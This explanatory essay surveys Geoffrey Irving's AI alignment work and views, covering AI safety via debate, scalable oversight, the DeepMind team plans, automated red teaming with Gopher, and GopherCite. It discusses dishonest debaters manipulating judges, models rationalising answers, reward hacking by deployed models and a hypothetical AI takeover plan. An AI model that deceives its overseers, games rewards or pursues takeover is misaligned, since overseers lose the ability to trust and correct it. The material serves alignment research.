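# Geoffrey Irving's public views on alignment strategy during the DeepMind years

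## What Irving believed about debate just before joining DeepMind

Geoffrey Irving is a computer scientist who works on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that do what people want. Before turning to alignment, Irving earned a PhD at Stanford, worked on computational physics and geometry at Pixar and Weta Digital, and co-led a Google Brain group that trained neural networks to prove theorems, according to LawZero's short biography, *Geoffrey Irving*. Irving joined OpenAI in 2017 and led its Reflection Team, then left for DeepMind in 2019, according to a comment Irving wrote on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. At DeepMind, Irving led the Scalable Alignment Team, which worked on helping people supervise strong models. Irving wrote in a farewell blog post, *Reflections on AISI* (2026), of leaving DeepMind in December 2023 to become a research director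 at the UK AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, and officially starting in April 2024.

Irving was still at OpenAI on 24 April 2019, the date on the slides for *Safety at OpenAI*, a talk about its safety research. Irving (2019) said the goal was for people to be able to rely on an AI system to do what they want, where what they want is something they would still want "even if we understood all the consequences". Most of the talk was about debate, a method for reaching that goal that Irving had helped invent the year before.

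### Why direct human feedback might fail

Nobody has a satisfactory formal definition of "moral" or "honest", so Irving's team wanted AI systems to learn what these words mean from people. The method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People answer many questions about which outputs are good, and a separate reward model learns to predict their answers. The AI system then trains by trial and error to score well with the reward model, which can rate far more outputs than people have time for.

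The procedure depends on people recognising good outputs. One of Irving's slides plots reward against AI strength, labelling the reward a human predicts, the actual reward, and human level. According to its heading, direct feedback "might break" for AGI, meaning AI with roughly human abilities across the board. Past human level, the output that looks best to a person can differ from the best output, and training rewards the one that looks best.

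People can misjudge much simpler things. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (6 March 2019), Irving cited an experiment in which social scientists answered job advertisements with pairs of CVs that were identical except for the names. CVs with white-sounding names drew significantly more callbacks than those with black-sounding names. A reward model that learned from those employers would learn the bias too. Irving hoped an AI assistant could point out the bias before the person decided.

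In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Irving used the board game Go to explain the same worry. A program that trains only against an opponent of fixed strength learns tricks that beat that opponent, but becomes a bad Go player. Irving also recalled arguing the point at a blackboard in 2018 or 2019 with Dario Amodei, then a colleague and now head of Anthropic. Amodei expected that a model trained on good behaviour would keep behaving well as it grew, while Irving expected a "phase shift" somewhere between human level and superintelligence, with all the training data coming from before the shift. Irving was recalling this view about seven years later, and stated it more firmly than on the slide, which used the word "might".

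### The debate game

If people cannot judge strong systems alone, other AI systems could help them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game for the purpose:

1. Two AI agents, Alice and Bob, see a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, 20 to 100 in all in the version Irving described in 2019.
4. A human judge decides who said the most true and useful thing.
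5. The winner gets +1 and the loser −1.

Because one side's gain is the other's loss, Bob has an incentive to expose Alice's mistakes. In the paper's holiday example, Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. A judge who stopped after Alice's objection would have picked Alaska for a bad reason.

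The possible debates about a question form a tree, with a branch for each thing a debater might say. The full case for an answer is the whole tree, which nobody could read. A single debate follows one path through it. Irving and colleagues argued that a path chosen by two strong opponents is evidence about the rest of the tree, because each has avoided branches where it would lose. Similarly, an amateur can guess which of two Go professionals is better from one game between them. After training, the debates can stop and users can take the answer directly. To save human time, a reward model can judge most of the training debates.

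Debate depends on the central claim of "AI safety via debate" that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." The paper treats this as an empirical claim that might hold in one setting and fail in another, and in 2018 there was little data to test it. The paper's one machine experiment used MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a weak classifier that saw only a few pixels, and two agents took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, one arguing for the true digit and one for a false one. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The gains are large, but pixels are unusually hard to lie with, because the lying agent could choose which ones to reveal but could not change their colour.

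Irving offered an anecdote about debates in words. OpenAI had staged a debate about quantum computing between two people who knew the subject, before a judge who did not. He told the Future of Life Institute that a debater who misdefines a technical term loses at once, because the opponent points to Wikipedia. A subtler liar who says that quantum computers can solve some class of problems has to name an algorithm, and the honest debater can then press on the details until the dispute comes down to a piece of algebra that the judge can check. Irving believed more generally that "there's not going to be magic in decision making" and that anyone with a better answer should be able to give reasons for it.

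In the same interview, Irving conceded that the reasons a debater gives may differ from its actual reasons. The April slides included an example of this problem, in which Bob says that Alice recommends a plan only because she wants to take over the world. The judge will ask for evidence, and Bob has none to show, even if training has let him see Alice's internal computations. Irving thought debate would have to be combined with interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, so that Bob could point to the malicious thought itself, though the details were "unclear for now".

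Debate grew out of amplification, an older scheme by Paul Christiano that has no opponent. In amplification, a person scores an answer by asking the AI subquestions and considering its replies, and the AI learns to answer the subquestions in the same way. Irving thought the two schemes were similar enough to borrow from each other. In his view, amplification stays closer to human behaviour because in its purest form it imitates people. But he thought debate gets further in a few steps, because a superhuman opponent can find the one weak point among a vast number of candidates, whereas a person using amplification would have to know what to ask.

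### The complexity analogy

The 2018 paper's theoretical case comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them. P is the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, which roughly means the work stays manageable as the problem grows. NP is the class whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, even if finding them is much harder, as with a large sudoku. PSPACE is the class a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP and is generally believed to contain much more, including perfect play in any game with a reasonable limit on its length.

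Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm that reads the question and the debaters' statements and returns true or false. They then asked which problems the AI could be trained to answer if it played perfectly.

| Statements | When the answer is "yes" | Class | Training analogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) | P | Supervised learning |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | Reinforcement learning |
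| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P | Two-round game |
| Polynomially many | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE | Game of variable length |

The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". The row with two statements therefore means that Alice has a statement x such that the judge sides with her whatever Bob replies. The last row holds because any PSPACE problem can be written as a formula that alternates ∃ and ∀, and playing the debate evaluates that formula.

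Counting primes illustrates how debate lets a weak judge settle a question too hard to answer alone. Alice states how many primes there are up to some enormous number, and how many lie in the lower half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and they repeat the process until one number is left for the judge to test. For numbers of 100 binary digits, this takes about 100 rounds, instead of checking about 10³⁰ numbers. The judge only has to add, subtract and test one number for primality.

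So, in principle, a judge's own ability to solve problems does not limit what the judge can supervise. Irving and his co-authors called these arguments "analogies only" and did not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. The analogy has two gaps. First, people are not polynomial-time algorithms. A commenter under Evan Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), which sorts several alignment schemes in this way, remarked that a person can solve a tiny instance of an NP-complete problem but cannot multiply a trillion numbers together, although that problem is in P. Second, the theorem assumes perfect players. Another commenter argued that no physical machine can solve problems outside P, so no machine can play a PSPACE debate perfectly, and a safety argument about perfect play therefore covers no system that anyone will build. The reply was that behaviour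 at the optimum is still worth knowing, as it is for other learning algorithms. That seems right, but the central claim about lies concerns imperfect debaters, whom the theorem does not cover. In his own slides, Irving worried about a debater too weak to find a counterargument that exists.

Irving also thought a theorem should "relativize" to be taken seriously, meaning that it stays true when everyone involved can consult the same black box, a device that answers questions without revealing how. The proof for debate relativizes because the players just play the game. On paper, a single AI talking to a judge who flips coins can also reach PSPACE, and two AIs that cannot communicate reach a larger class, NEXP. But those proofs require rewriting the judge's procedure as algebra over a finite field and then asking about points that correspond to no ordinary question, and nobody can rewrite a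 human that way. The rule therefore picks out theorems that could still hold when a person replaces the algorithm. Irving also argued from machine learning that an agent that plays well only on sensible Go boards will play badly once the algebra has scrambled the board. Irving still held to the rule in a June 2025 post, "The need to relativise in debate".

The analogy comes up again in an EA Forum thread, *What are the coolest topics in AI safety*. The thread was running by 19 May 2022, so Irving's answer most likely dates from the middle of the DeepMind years. Irving wrote that debate with cross-examination, in which one side may question a copy of the other, reaches the complexity class NEXP. *AI safety via market making* describes a scheme in which one model predicts what a person will end up thinking about a question, and a second model looks for the statement that would most change the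 prediction. If the judge can also use pointers to handle texts too long to read, market making goes further and reaches R, the class of all problems a computer can decide.

Irving did not believe that last result. It ignored practical limits on human data, and Irving suspected further obstacles, though without a formal model of them. In the same comment, Irving pointed out a flaw in the analogy for debate. A losing debater may try a risky lie in the hope that the judge believes it. The theory models the judge as an algorithm that always gives the same verdict on the same transcript, which leaves no room for such a gamble, so it cannot distinguish schemes that encourage these lies from schemes that discourage them. Irving defended the whole approach modestly, on the grounds that people are unreliable and that, other things being equal, a scheme in a higher class should give them more help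 in noticing problems.

### Are people good enough judges?

In April 2019 Irving believed that debate and amplification require a judge above some threshold of reasoning ability and morality combined. Below it, debate "gets nowhere or ends in disaster", while above it, debate can align agents much stronger than the judge, "hopefully all the way to safe superintelligence". Irving called this "mostly an educated guess", which Christiano shared, and said that the complexity analogies supported it "a bit". In the prime-counting game, which illustrates that support, a judge who can subtract gets the right answer about a range no one could search, but a judge who makes mistakes in subtraction may rule against an accurate accusation, however long the debate is.

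Irving also felt that humans are close to the level of reasoning debate needs, which would be an odd coincidence. The slides offer a historical explanation. Life evolved slowly for about four billion years, until roughly 70,000 BC, and humans have taken over the world in the short time since. Perhaps that happened because human reasoning had crossed a threshold. If debate needs about the same level of reasoning, humans would still be only a little above it, since they built their civilisation soon after reaching it.

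This argument explains the coincidence but gives little reason to think there is one. It assumes that judging debates and building a civilisation require the same ability, whereas a civilisation draws on many people who pass on tools and writing over generations, and a judge reads one transcript. It also assumes that the threshold is about reasoning, which leaves out morality, and humanity's conquest of the planet is not reassuring evidence about that. Irving's practical conclusion still holds despite these objections. If nobody knows how far human judges are from the threshold, or on which side, someone should find out and try to widen the margin.

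Irving suggested measuring the margin by pushing debate until it failed. Researchers would pick a subject where they knew the truth, pay debaters more for a successful lie than for successful honesty, and raise the premium until honest debaters lost. They would then fit a mathematical model to the results and extrapolate. Irving had tried to build such models from game trees but had not found "satisfactory versions". The proposals for widening the margin were to impose structure and politeness on the debates, learn more from each human judgement, have models predict their own uncertainty, and improve the policy environment around AI development.

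The study of human beings was at the top of that list. If an alignment scheme depends on how well people judge, someone has to test it on people, and that takes different training from the mathematics and programming most safety researchers know. OpenAI was trying to hire social scientists for this work, and Irving and Amanda Askell had made the case for them in the 2019 article "AI Safety Needs Social Scientists". After moving to DeepMind, Irving reported working with social scientists in governance, ethics and psychology. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton et al., 2025), which Irving co-authored, still listed "good human input" among the things debate needs in order to work.

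## The Scalable Alignment Team's 2022 plan and how colleagues' approaches differed

By 2022 DeepMind had two alignment teams. Irving led the Scalable Alignment Team, and Rohin Shah spoke publicly for the Alignment Team. In May, Shah and Irving (2022) advertised jobs on both teams in *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams*, where they also explained what Irving's team planned to do and how the teams divided the problem.

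### Three failures and three remedies

Shah and Irving began with the ordinary way to make an AI agent. Developers train a model to predict text from the internet, then fine-tune it on useful tasks while people judge its work. This could fail because the people judge badly, because the agent reaches its answers by reasoning nobody sees, or because an agent that reasons well in training goes wrong in a new situation.

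Suppose a hospital asks such an agent which drugs to adopt. The agent reads the trial reports, and doctors rate its advice. If the doctors overlook an error, training rewards the error. If the agent favours drugs whose reports sound confident, its advice may be right for a while, and the doctors will not know that it is right for a bad reason. If the training cases involved only adults, nobody knows how the agent will reason about infants.

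The plan had a remedy for each failure. The AI would help its supervisors by explaining itself, citing evidence and arguing against itself when it was wrong. Supervisors would also get advice from peers, experts and the wider public. Researchers would make the AI's explanations match its real reasoning, either by having it reason in the open or by studying its internals. Finally, they would red team the AI by searching for inputs that cause failures ordinary use does not reveal.

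Shah and Irving did not think that any remedy would be enough without the others. The table applies their reasons to the hospital.

| Remedies in use | Remaining problem | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Help for supervisors | Rationalisation | The agent picks a drug for a bad reason, then finds respectable trials to cite. |
| Matching explanations | Too much to read | The agent discloses its real reasoning, which draws on every trial and would take years to read. |
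| Help and matching explanations | Rare failures | The advice is sound in every case the doctors examined, but wrong for patients with an uncommon kidney disease. |
| Red teaming | No definition of failure | Testers find that the agent rejects a standard treatment, and cannot tell whether this is a mistake or a discovery. |

Shah and Irving thought that a full record of an agent's reasoning might fill terabytes even after compression. The record could grow exponentially if the agent used advanced shortcuts that someone had to spell out in steps people could follow.

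The plan is also somewhat circular, because testers need good supervision to recognise a failure, and supervisors need testers to check their supervision. Each can improve the other over several rounds, but an error shared by the doctors, the explanations and the testers would survive every round. Shah and Irving presented the plan as only a partial answer and expected its parts to overlap. In cross-examination, for instance, one agent questions what its opponent would have said in other circumstances, which makes red teaming part of training. Their example of help for supervisors was debate, which they now interpret loosely as the idea that "agents should critique themselves".

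### Explaining honestly and explaining well

Irving described his part of the alignment problem in a July 2022 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, AXRP's *16 - Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*. Filan had asked about eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when training might reward it for saying something else. Irving thought many safety researchers worked on questions of this kind, about whether a model will explain itself at all or will ignore the game people have set up and deceive them. He mostly assumed that the model would roughly try to explain itself, and worked on making the game powerful and forgiving of human mistakes, so that a small amount of human judgement could align a strong agent.

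Irving distinguished the two problems with a "cartoon story" in which someone has solved ELK but not scalable oversight. Models in that world answer basic questions about what they are doing and do not deceive people in basic ways. But a model that has drawn a conclusion from 100 terabytes of data still cannot convey its reasons. The hospital's agent might truthfully report that it prefers a drug because of a pattern across thousands of trials, but this would not help the doctors decide whether to agree. They need to see the part of the argument that matters most to that decision, which scalable oversight is meant to find.

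The opposite case, in which oversight works but ELK does not, is more dangerous because the doctors may get a persuasive rationalisation. Irving's work therefore depended on a solution that other people had yet to find. In the same interview he called the study of language models' internals "nascent". The argument also depends heavily on the word "roughly", because Irving did not say how much dishonesty a forgiving game could tolerate. He and Shah did expect that better help for supervisors would make explanations more faithful, since it would reveal more of the considerations behind an answer.

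Irving had a practical reason for testing these ideas on language models. People explain what they want in language, so he expected any alignment method to have to handle language as well as the AI's task. If the task also involves only language, researchers have fewer things to build.

### Does better oversight speed up AGI?

The team's theory of change was that people would keep what Irving called "a decent purchase" on what AI systems were doing, and why, as the systems grew stronger. On AXRP, Filan put the main objection to Irving, which was that this work is close to ordinary research on making AI more capable and so might make the problem worse. Irving mostly agreed that the worry was relevant. He explained that an algorithm that turns weak human feedback into powerful behaviour is useful to anyone who wants powerful behaviour.

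Irving defended work that came with capability gains by appealing to differential progress, the idea that research can be worthwhile if it advances safety more than capabilities. He did not believe that honest explanations alone could solve alignment, because people would still misjudge complicated ones, so he felt "forced into" this work. He also conceded that it carried a real risk of accelerating AGI.

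This shows at most that someone has to develop scalable oversight, not that developing it early at a company trying to build AGI leaves the world safer than developing it later or elsewhere. To show that, Irving would have needed to estimate how much each advance speeds up the arrival of AGI and how much it improves people's control over AI systems, and he gave no such estimate.

Events soon supported the premise of the objection. In June 2023 Shah told Wiblin and Harris (2023), in *#154 – Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, that developers already had the capabilities for many useful products, and that the bottleneck was getting models to do good things and not bad ones. Alignment research that removes this bottleneck also helps to sell AI. Shah also said that OpenAI and Anthropic had made scalable oversight a priority. DeepMind's abstention might therefore have slowed AGI very little, though by the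 same reasoning its participation might have added little to safety.

Irving's own later views make the defence harder to sustain. In 2026 he told 80,000 Hours that companies could probably use trial and error to find oversight methods that push AI well past human level, but that they might pick methods that fail at alignment. Developers can discover mistakes about capabilities by testing the system. In Irving's account of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, one version seemed superhuman when it played against itself but then lost badly to a human, and the developers fixed it. Developers might not discover a mistake about alignment until the AI takes over. Irving imagined a superintelligent AI for which each kind of mistake happens 20% of the time. After a capabilities mistake, developers would lose a generation of models but could try again, which they could not do after an alignment mistake.

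If that is right, oversight research improves capabilities fairly reliably, but it improves safety only if researchers choose methods that still work above human level. The argument from differential progress is then strongest for research on how to tell good methods from bad ones, and weaker for research that only makes oversight work better on current models.

### How the two teams worked

Shah and Irving said that, roughly, Shah's Alignment Team generated approaches to alignment and Irving's Scalable Alignment Team made them scale. Irving's team ran a few focused projects on the strongest models available, while Shah's ran many small ones. Members of Shah's team could start almost any project if they convinced a manager and enough collaborators that it would reduce existential risk. In 2022 these projects included building examples of models that learn the wrong goal, studying how language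 models work internally, and explaining grokking, in which a network suddenly begins to generalise long after it has memorised its training data.

The teams also chose different problems. The Alignment Team wanted to prevent AI systems from knowingly acting against their designers' wishes. Irving's team also wanted to remove subtle biases and factual errors that people would normally miss. If the hospital's agent repeats a mistake from a medical textbook and believes it, that is a problem for Irving's team but not for Shah's. Shah kept to this distinction in 2023, when he told Wiblin and Harris that he was aiming for an AI that does not intentionally deceive people, not one that never errs. When a model made a mistake, he wanted to know whether it had been capable of avoiding it, and he admitted that there was no easy way to tell. Irving's broader target avoids this difficulty, since an error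 counts whether or not the model could have avoided it. But it also includes many more things to fix, some of which have little to do with catastrophe.

The Alignment Team and Irving's Scalable Alignment Team worked on different problems, which called for different evidence. The Alignment Team used conceptual arguments to judge whether a technique could plausibly scale, which let it work faster but gave it less useful feedback from reality. For *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022), eight of its members recorded how far they agreed with each of a list of arguments that AGI would end in disaster. Irving's team relied more on large models and on experiments with people. DeepMind explained in a job advertisement, *Research Scientist, Machine Learning, Scalable Alignment*, that the team was hiring cognitive scientists because its uncertainties were about humans as well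 as machine learning.

The approaches differed in degree. Replying to applicants under *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams*, Shah wrote that he did not trust conceptual reasoning from people with very little understanding of how AI systems work in practice. Irving had come to language models from thought experiments and toy mathematics. The teams had common roots in *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), which Irving wrote with Zachary Kenton, Tom Everitt and other DeepMind colleagues. It examined how a language agent can come to deceive or manipulate people because its designers accidentally gave it the wrong objective. Everitt later led a project on the Alignment Team. The joint paper is consistent with the 2022 plan, in which neither team's work was enough alone.

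### Does every method have to contain a superintelligence?

When Wiblin and Harris asked Shah which DeepMind projects he was enthusiastic about, he named scalable oversight, which was Irving's side of the work, along with interpretability and tests for dangerous capabilities. He described having a model criticise its own answer so that a human rater notices a flaw, and said that DeepMind was building up to proposals like debate. He also thought partial interpretability could help in this process, the sort of combination the 2022 plan had called for. If researchers understood a fifth of a network's neurons, they could show raters which of these had most influenced an answer. A rater who saw a neuron for pandemics activate during a question about religion would know to look more closely.

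But Shah rejected the standard, common on LessWrong (a forum where many people write about AI risk), that a safety technique helps only if it could contain a superintelligence. This followed from the Alignment Team's strategy, which Victoria Krakovna and Shah set out in 2023. They expected AGI to be a large model fine-tuned with human feedback, and thought that a dangerous desire for power would arise mainly during the fine-tuning. They planned to steer the model away from misalignment during training, so they did not need techniques that could defeat a superintelligence already working against them.

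The strategy divided DeepMind's work into components, which build an aligned model, and enablers, which detect a dangerous one. Irving's team worked mostly on components. Krakovna and Shah relied more on enablers than OpenAI did because they were less confident that the components would work by default. This caution makes sense because they thought the danger came from fine-tuning. Scalable oversight fine-tunes the model using better judgements, but if those judgements are still wrong, it trains the model in the wrong direction.

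Irving could accept that no single method has to control a superintelligence on its own, and he had never claimed that debate would work without interpretability. The deeper disagreement is about whether experience with weaker systems will carry over to stronger ones. Shah told Wiblin and Harris that capabilities would improve continuously, perhaps very fast, without "one distinct point where everything goes crazy". Irving expected a phase shift near human level. Both could be right, because a model's abilities can rise smoothly past the point where its supervisors can check its work.

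Their later interviews made the disagreement clearer. On 4 December 2025 Shah told Wiblin that catastrophic misalignment was plausible but that no argument made him expect it by default. He granted some risk that AI systems would generalise differently once they could take over, but thought that people could already practise on the underlying problems, such as supervising superhuman systems. Because companies were then running reinforcement learning on tasks of a week at most, he also expected models to learn to grab short-term reward rather than form the long-term ambitions that make seeking power worthwhile.

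When Tom Reed asked about this argument in an 80,000 Hours interview on 29 June 2026, Irving called it "completely wrong". He argued that a plan to take over the world might last for years and still consist of tasks that each take less than a week, including writing the plan, so a model trained only on short tasks might be able to carry it out. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks such a model would be incapable of a takeover, but a weaker one to Shah, whose claim was about the model's goals. Irving's example starts with a model that already has a goal lasting several years, and Shah doubts that a model trained only on short tasks would acquire one.

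Irving had other grounds for distrusting generalisation. He told 80,000 Hours about Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that in about 2022 had learned to answer factual questions without being racist. When the team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote horrible poems about racism. Reed objected that stronger models should generalise better. Irving agreed that they probably do, but thought people should not rely on it so heavily. One weak chatbot is little evidence of how the models of 2026 behave. Irving's better evidence was that models already on the market still reward hacked, meaning they got a high score without doing the task as intended, even though companies had tried hard to stop this.

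### Working on safety inside a company

In 2024 Irving told TIME that he had left industry because even companies that wanted to put safety ahead of economic pressure were "not in a position where that's easy to do", and because technical progress on alignment had been too slow. He turned to coordination and to the British government. By 2026 he thought that many safety researchers at AI companies should make a similar move. He reasoned that the companies already had many safety researchers, so one more would add less there than in a government or a nonprofit, and that colleagues would probably take over some of a departing researcher's work. He added that it would probably be bad if everyone left at once.

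Shah drew nearly the opposite conclusion from similar experience. He told Wiblin that Gemini, Google's main AI model, has to satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements, and that a change made for safety can upset others in ways nobody predicted, so a company can make only a few safety improvements at a time. Shah thought this called for more people inside who could get obvious improvements into the product. In his view, company safety teams were probably the biggest influence on how safe AI systems are at a technical level.

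Irving's argument depends on how easily a company can replace the person who leaves. Shah's account is evidence that people who can implement safety measures are scarce, at least at Google DeepMind, so the returns to employing more of them may not have diminished much. The argument is more convincing for researchers with ideas, whom Shah's team now needed less. It also depends on what a government can do with these researchers. Irving had found that other governments paid more attention to research by independent groups when the AI Security Institute presented it alongside its own.

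Shah and Irving were closer on policy. In 2023 Shah favoured slowing AI progress worldwide if someone could enforce it, although he warned that a poorly designed pause might give safety researchers less time with the best models without delaying dangerous ones. In 2025 he thought governance was more likely than safety research to fall behind during very rapid AI progress, and named speeding up governance as one of two things he would work on if he changed careers. Irving said in 2026 that the right time to slow down was "now", or some time in the past.

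They disagreed about whether safety research would keep up with capabilities research. Shah thought the two were so similar that an AI able to accelerate one could accelerate the other. Irving thought only capabilities researchers could keep measuring their progress and correcting their mistakes all the way to superintelligence. This shaped his judgement of the leading companies' plans, which he described as a mixture of training models to have good character, scalable oversight and close monitoring. He told 80,000 Hours that the mixture "could work", but that nobody had a strong argument that it would, because all the evidence came from systems that were not superintelligent.

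That month he had helped to launch a nonprofit, since renamed Resolution, to look for stronger arguments. In *Import AI 461*, Clark (2026) reported that its founders came from the AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a group that works on alignment theory. In *Sequent*, Irving, Alex HT and colleagues wrote that the companies' experiments were unlikely to give confidence, before someone trained a superintelligence, that things would go well. They planned a range of theoretical and experimental bets, any of which could fail. This plan resembles Shah's 2022 portfolio more than Irving's small number of focused projects.

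Meanwhile, DeepMind's two teams had become one, the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, with Shah among its leaders. It continued Irving's line of research, and one of its goals for 2025 was to show that some form of debate beats strong alternatives on a realistic, difficult task. But Shah preferred a steady series of achievable projects to attempts at a breakthrough, and by 2026 the team expected to spend a growing share of its effort on putting its research into practice. The team usually focused on AI of roughly human intelligence whose advantage comes from speed and numbers, whereas Irving was now working on AI above that level.

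## Debate in 2022: what had changed, what was tested and what was unsolved

Three years after Irving joined DeepMind, debate was still central to his plans, but he had not yet built a debate system. In *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, Filan asked what had happened to debate, and Irving replied that he was "building up towards it". His team had tried parts of the system, but not debates with many rounds, so he did not know which versions would work.

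### A judge who can speak

In the 2018 game, the judge stayed silent until the verdict. Irving now thought this was obviously wrong, because people need to ask clarifying questions and say what they think so far, in case they have misunderstood. He expected most of this to happen without a special rule, because an AI trained to win should learn to ask the judge what they think. A debater who has argued honestly and wonders whether she is winning can ask, then change her approach before the verdict if the judge has misread a point or favours her opponent.

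Filan worried that debaters would ask too many questions if nothing discouraged them, which would take up too much human time. He also worried that the answers would teach the debaters about the judge, which could help a dishonest one to manipulate the verdict. Irving thought the benefits strongly outweighed these drawbacks. He would not feel safe with a strong, malicious debater whose only handicap was a poor understanding of the judge, and he did not trust "safety by obfuscation". He wanted the honest debater to win even when the debaters knew the judge well.

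That seems the right standard for strong systems, which would probably learn a lot about people from their training data anyway. But it makes safety depend heavily on the debate game itself. If a well-informed debater has a lie that the judge will believe, the judge is no longer protected by being unfamiliar to the debater. Training also has to find the honest strategy. In 2026, when Irving and his co-founders launched Resolution, they wrote that debate is "useless" if its safe equilibria (states in which neither side gains by changing its strategy) "cannot be reached by practical training".

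Irving had also become less attached to any one design. He was "pretty confident" that future models would critique themselves, but less sure about the rest of the scheme. That position is easier to defend than the original proposal, partly because it claims less. The 2018 theorem applies to two opponents who play perfectly, not to a model that comments on its own answer.

All these versions need language, since people and machines have to talk problems through. At OpenAI, Irving and his colleagues had started with summaries, because a judge seemed to need only the article to check one. Irving later decided this was a mistake. A good summary may explain jargon that the article leaves undefined, and many summaries in one dataset included currency conversions that the writers had looked up elsewhere. He now wanted people to be able to ask a model about anything, and the model to be able to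 look up what it needed, so that researchers would meet practical problems early.

### An automatic opponent

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, by Ethan Perez, Irving and colleagues, tried out the adversarial part of debate. One language model writes questions that are meant to make another misbehave. Irving described the method to Filan:

1. Researchers show the attacking model a few example questions, or just the start of a numbered list.
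2. The attacker writes a large number of questions, such as a million, and the target model answers them.
3. A classifier flags answers that look toxic, inaccurate or otherwise bad.
4. People, or another slow and careful process, check the flagged answers.
5. Researchers can strengthen the attacker by training it on the questions that worked, or by reinforcement learning with the classifier's score as the reward.

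The classifier can flag many harmless answers as long as it misses few bad ones. If it flags 1% of a million answers, people have 10,000 to check instead of a million. But nobody will check the bad answers it misses. Irving's team used people's verdicts to improve the classifier over several rounds, which helps only with the kinds of failure that people see and recognise.

The team used Gopher, a DeepMind language model, as both attacker and target so that the two would have the same abilities. Irving called this a "very primitive" example of the self-play in debate. The team found failures easily and could aim the attacker at one kind, such as leaks of private information. But it trained only the attacker, and the target could not argue back. The experiment therefore showed that a model can find another model's faults, but did not test whether a person can judge a dispute between them.

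### Answers that quote their sources

A debate has to end in something the judge can check, and people know too few facts to settle most disputes from memory. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) provided quotations that a judge could check. Its system, GopherCite, was a 280-billion-parameter version of Gopher that read pages from a Google search, then wrote an answer and a supporting quotation. Software forced the quotation to match the page word for word.

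Human raters marked an answer as plausible if it was a reasonable reply, and as supported if the quotation was enough to convince them that it was true. They also chose between pairs of answers. GopherCite used a reward model trained on 33,242 rated pairs to pick the best of up to 64 attempts at each question. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, one version's first attempt was both plausible and supported 50% of the time. Picking from 64 attempts raised this to 80%, close to the 83.5% for reference answers written by people. On ELI5, a set of questions that ask for simple explanations, the best version reached 67%.

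GopherCite could also reply "I don't know" when its best attempt scored below a threshold. The table gives the results as approximate numbers of answers per 100 questions, counting an answer as good if raters found it both plausible and supported.

| Questions | Policy | Good answers | Bad answers | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answer all | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Natural Questions | Decline 30 | 63 | 7 | 90% |
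| ELI5 | Answer all | 67 | 33 | 67% |
| ELI5 | Decline 30 | 56 | 14 | 80% |

On the factual questions, GopherCite avoids 13 bad answers but gives up 17 good ones. On the explanations, it avoids 19 and gives up 11. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much worse a bad answer is than no answer. The test sets had only 115 and 121 questions, so the true rates could easily be several points higher or lower.

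An answer can be plausible and supported by its quote but still false. On TruthfulQA, a deliberately tricky set of questions, raters found 59.3% of answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Requiring a quote encourages this mistake, because a page explaining that Red Bull does not make people grow wings is hard to find. GopherCite correctly answered that people use all of their brain, since articles debunk the myth that they use only 10%. The gap between supported and truthful answers is probably smaller for ordinary questions, but Irving told Filan that the team had no good estimate of it.

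Filan also worried that the training rewarded convincing evidence whether or not it was the model's real reason for its answer. Irving thought interpretability would have to deal with that. He agreed that one quotation was not enough and planned to let an opponent reply with others. For instance, if GopherCite cited a study, the opponent could cite failed attempts to replicate it.

### Choosing what to ask people

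Because human judgements are expensive, Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, looked for a way to choose the ones that would improve a reward model most. This requires separating uncertainty that more judgements could reduce from uncertainty that would remain however many were collected, as when a rater's answer depends on mood. Researchers should ask raters about cases with the first kind of uncertainty and avoid those with the second.

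Gleave and Irving trained an ensemble of reward models to predict which of two summaries people would prefer. Each model started as a copy of the same language model with a new random final layer, and was trained on its own random selection of the data. Disagreement between the models was supposed to show which comparisons they could still learn from. Gleave and Irving used it to choose 4,096 comparisons from a pool of 92,858, but the models learned no more from these than from comparisons picked at random.

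To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained another model on all the data and treated its predictions as the truth, so they could check whether the ensemble's members disagreed most where the ensemble was most wrong. The correlation was at most 0.36, so disagreement explained no more than about 13% of the variance in error. However, the ensemble's overall confidence was well calibrated, so predictions made with 80% confidence were right about 80% of the time. The ensemble could estimate how often it would be wrong, but it could not identify which errors more data would fix.

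Gleave and Irving suspected that copies of one language model were too similar to disagree usefully, although Irving told Filan there might be other reasons. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) later reported more encouraging results with a different design, finding that predictions with low uncertainty were far more reliable. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared common methods and found that a reward model's size and initialisation mattered most, which is consistent with Gleave and Irving's suspicion but does not confirm it. GopherCite could decline questions without solving the problem, because a model that must either answer immediately or decline only needs an estimate of how likely it is to be wrong.

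### When nobody can find the flaw

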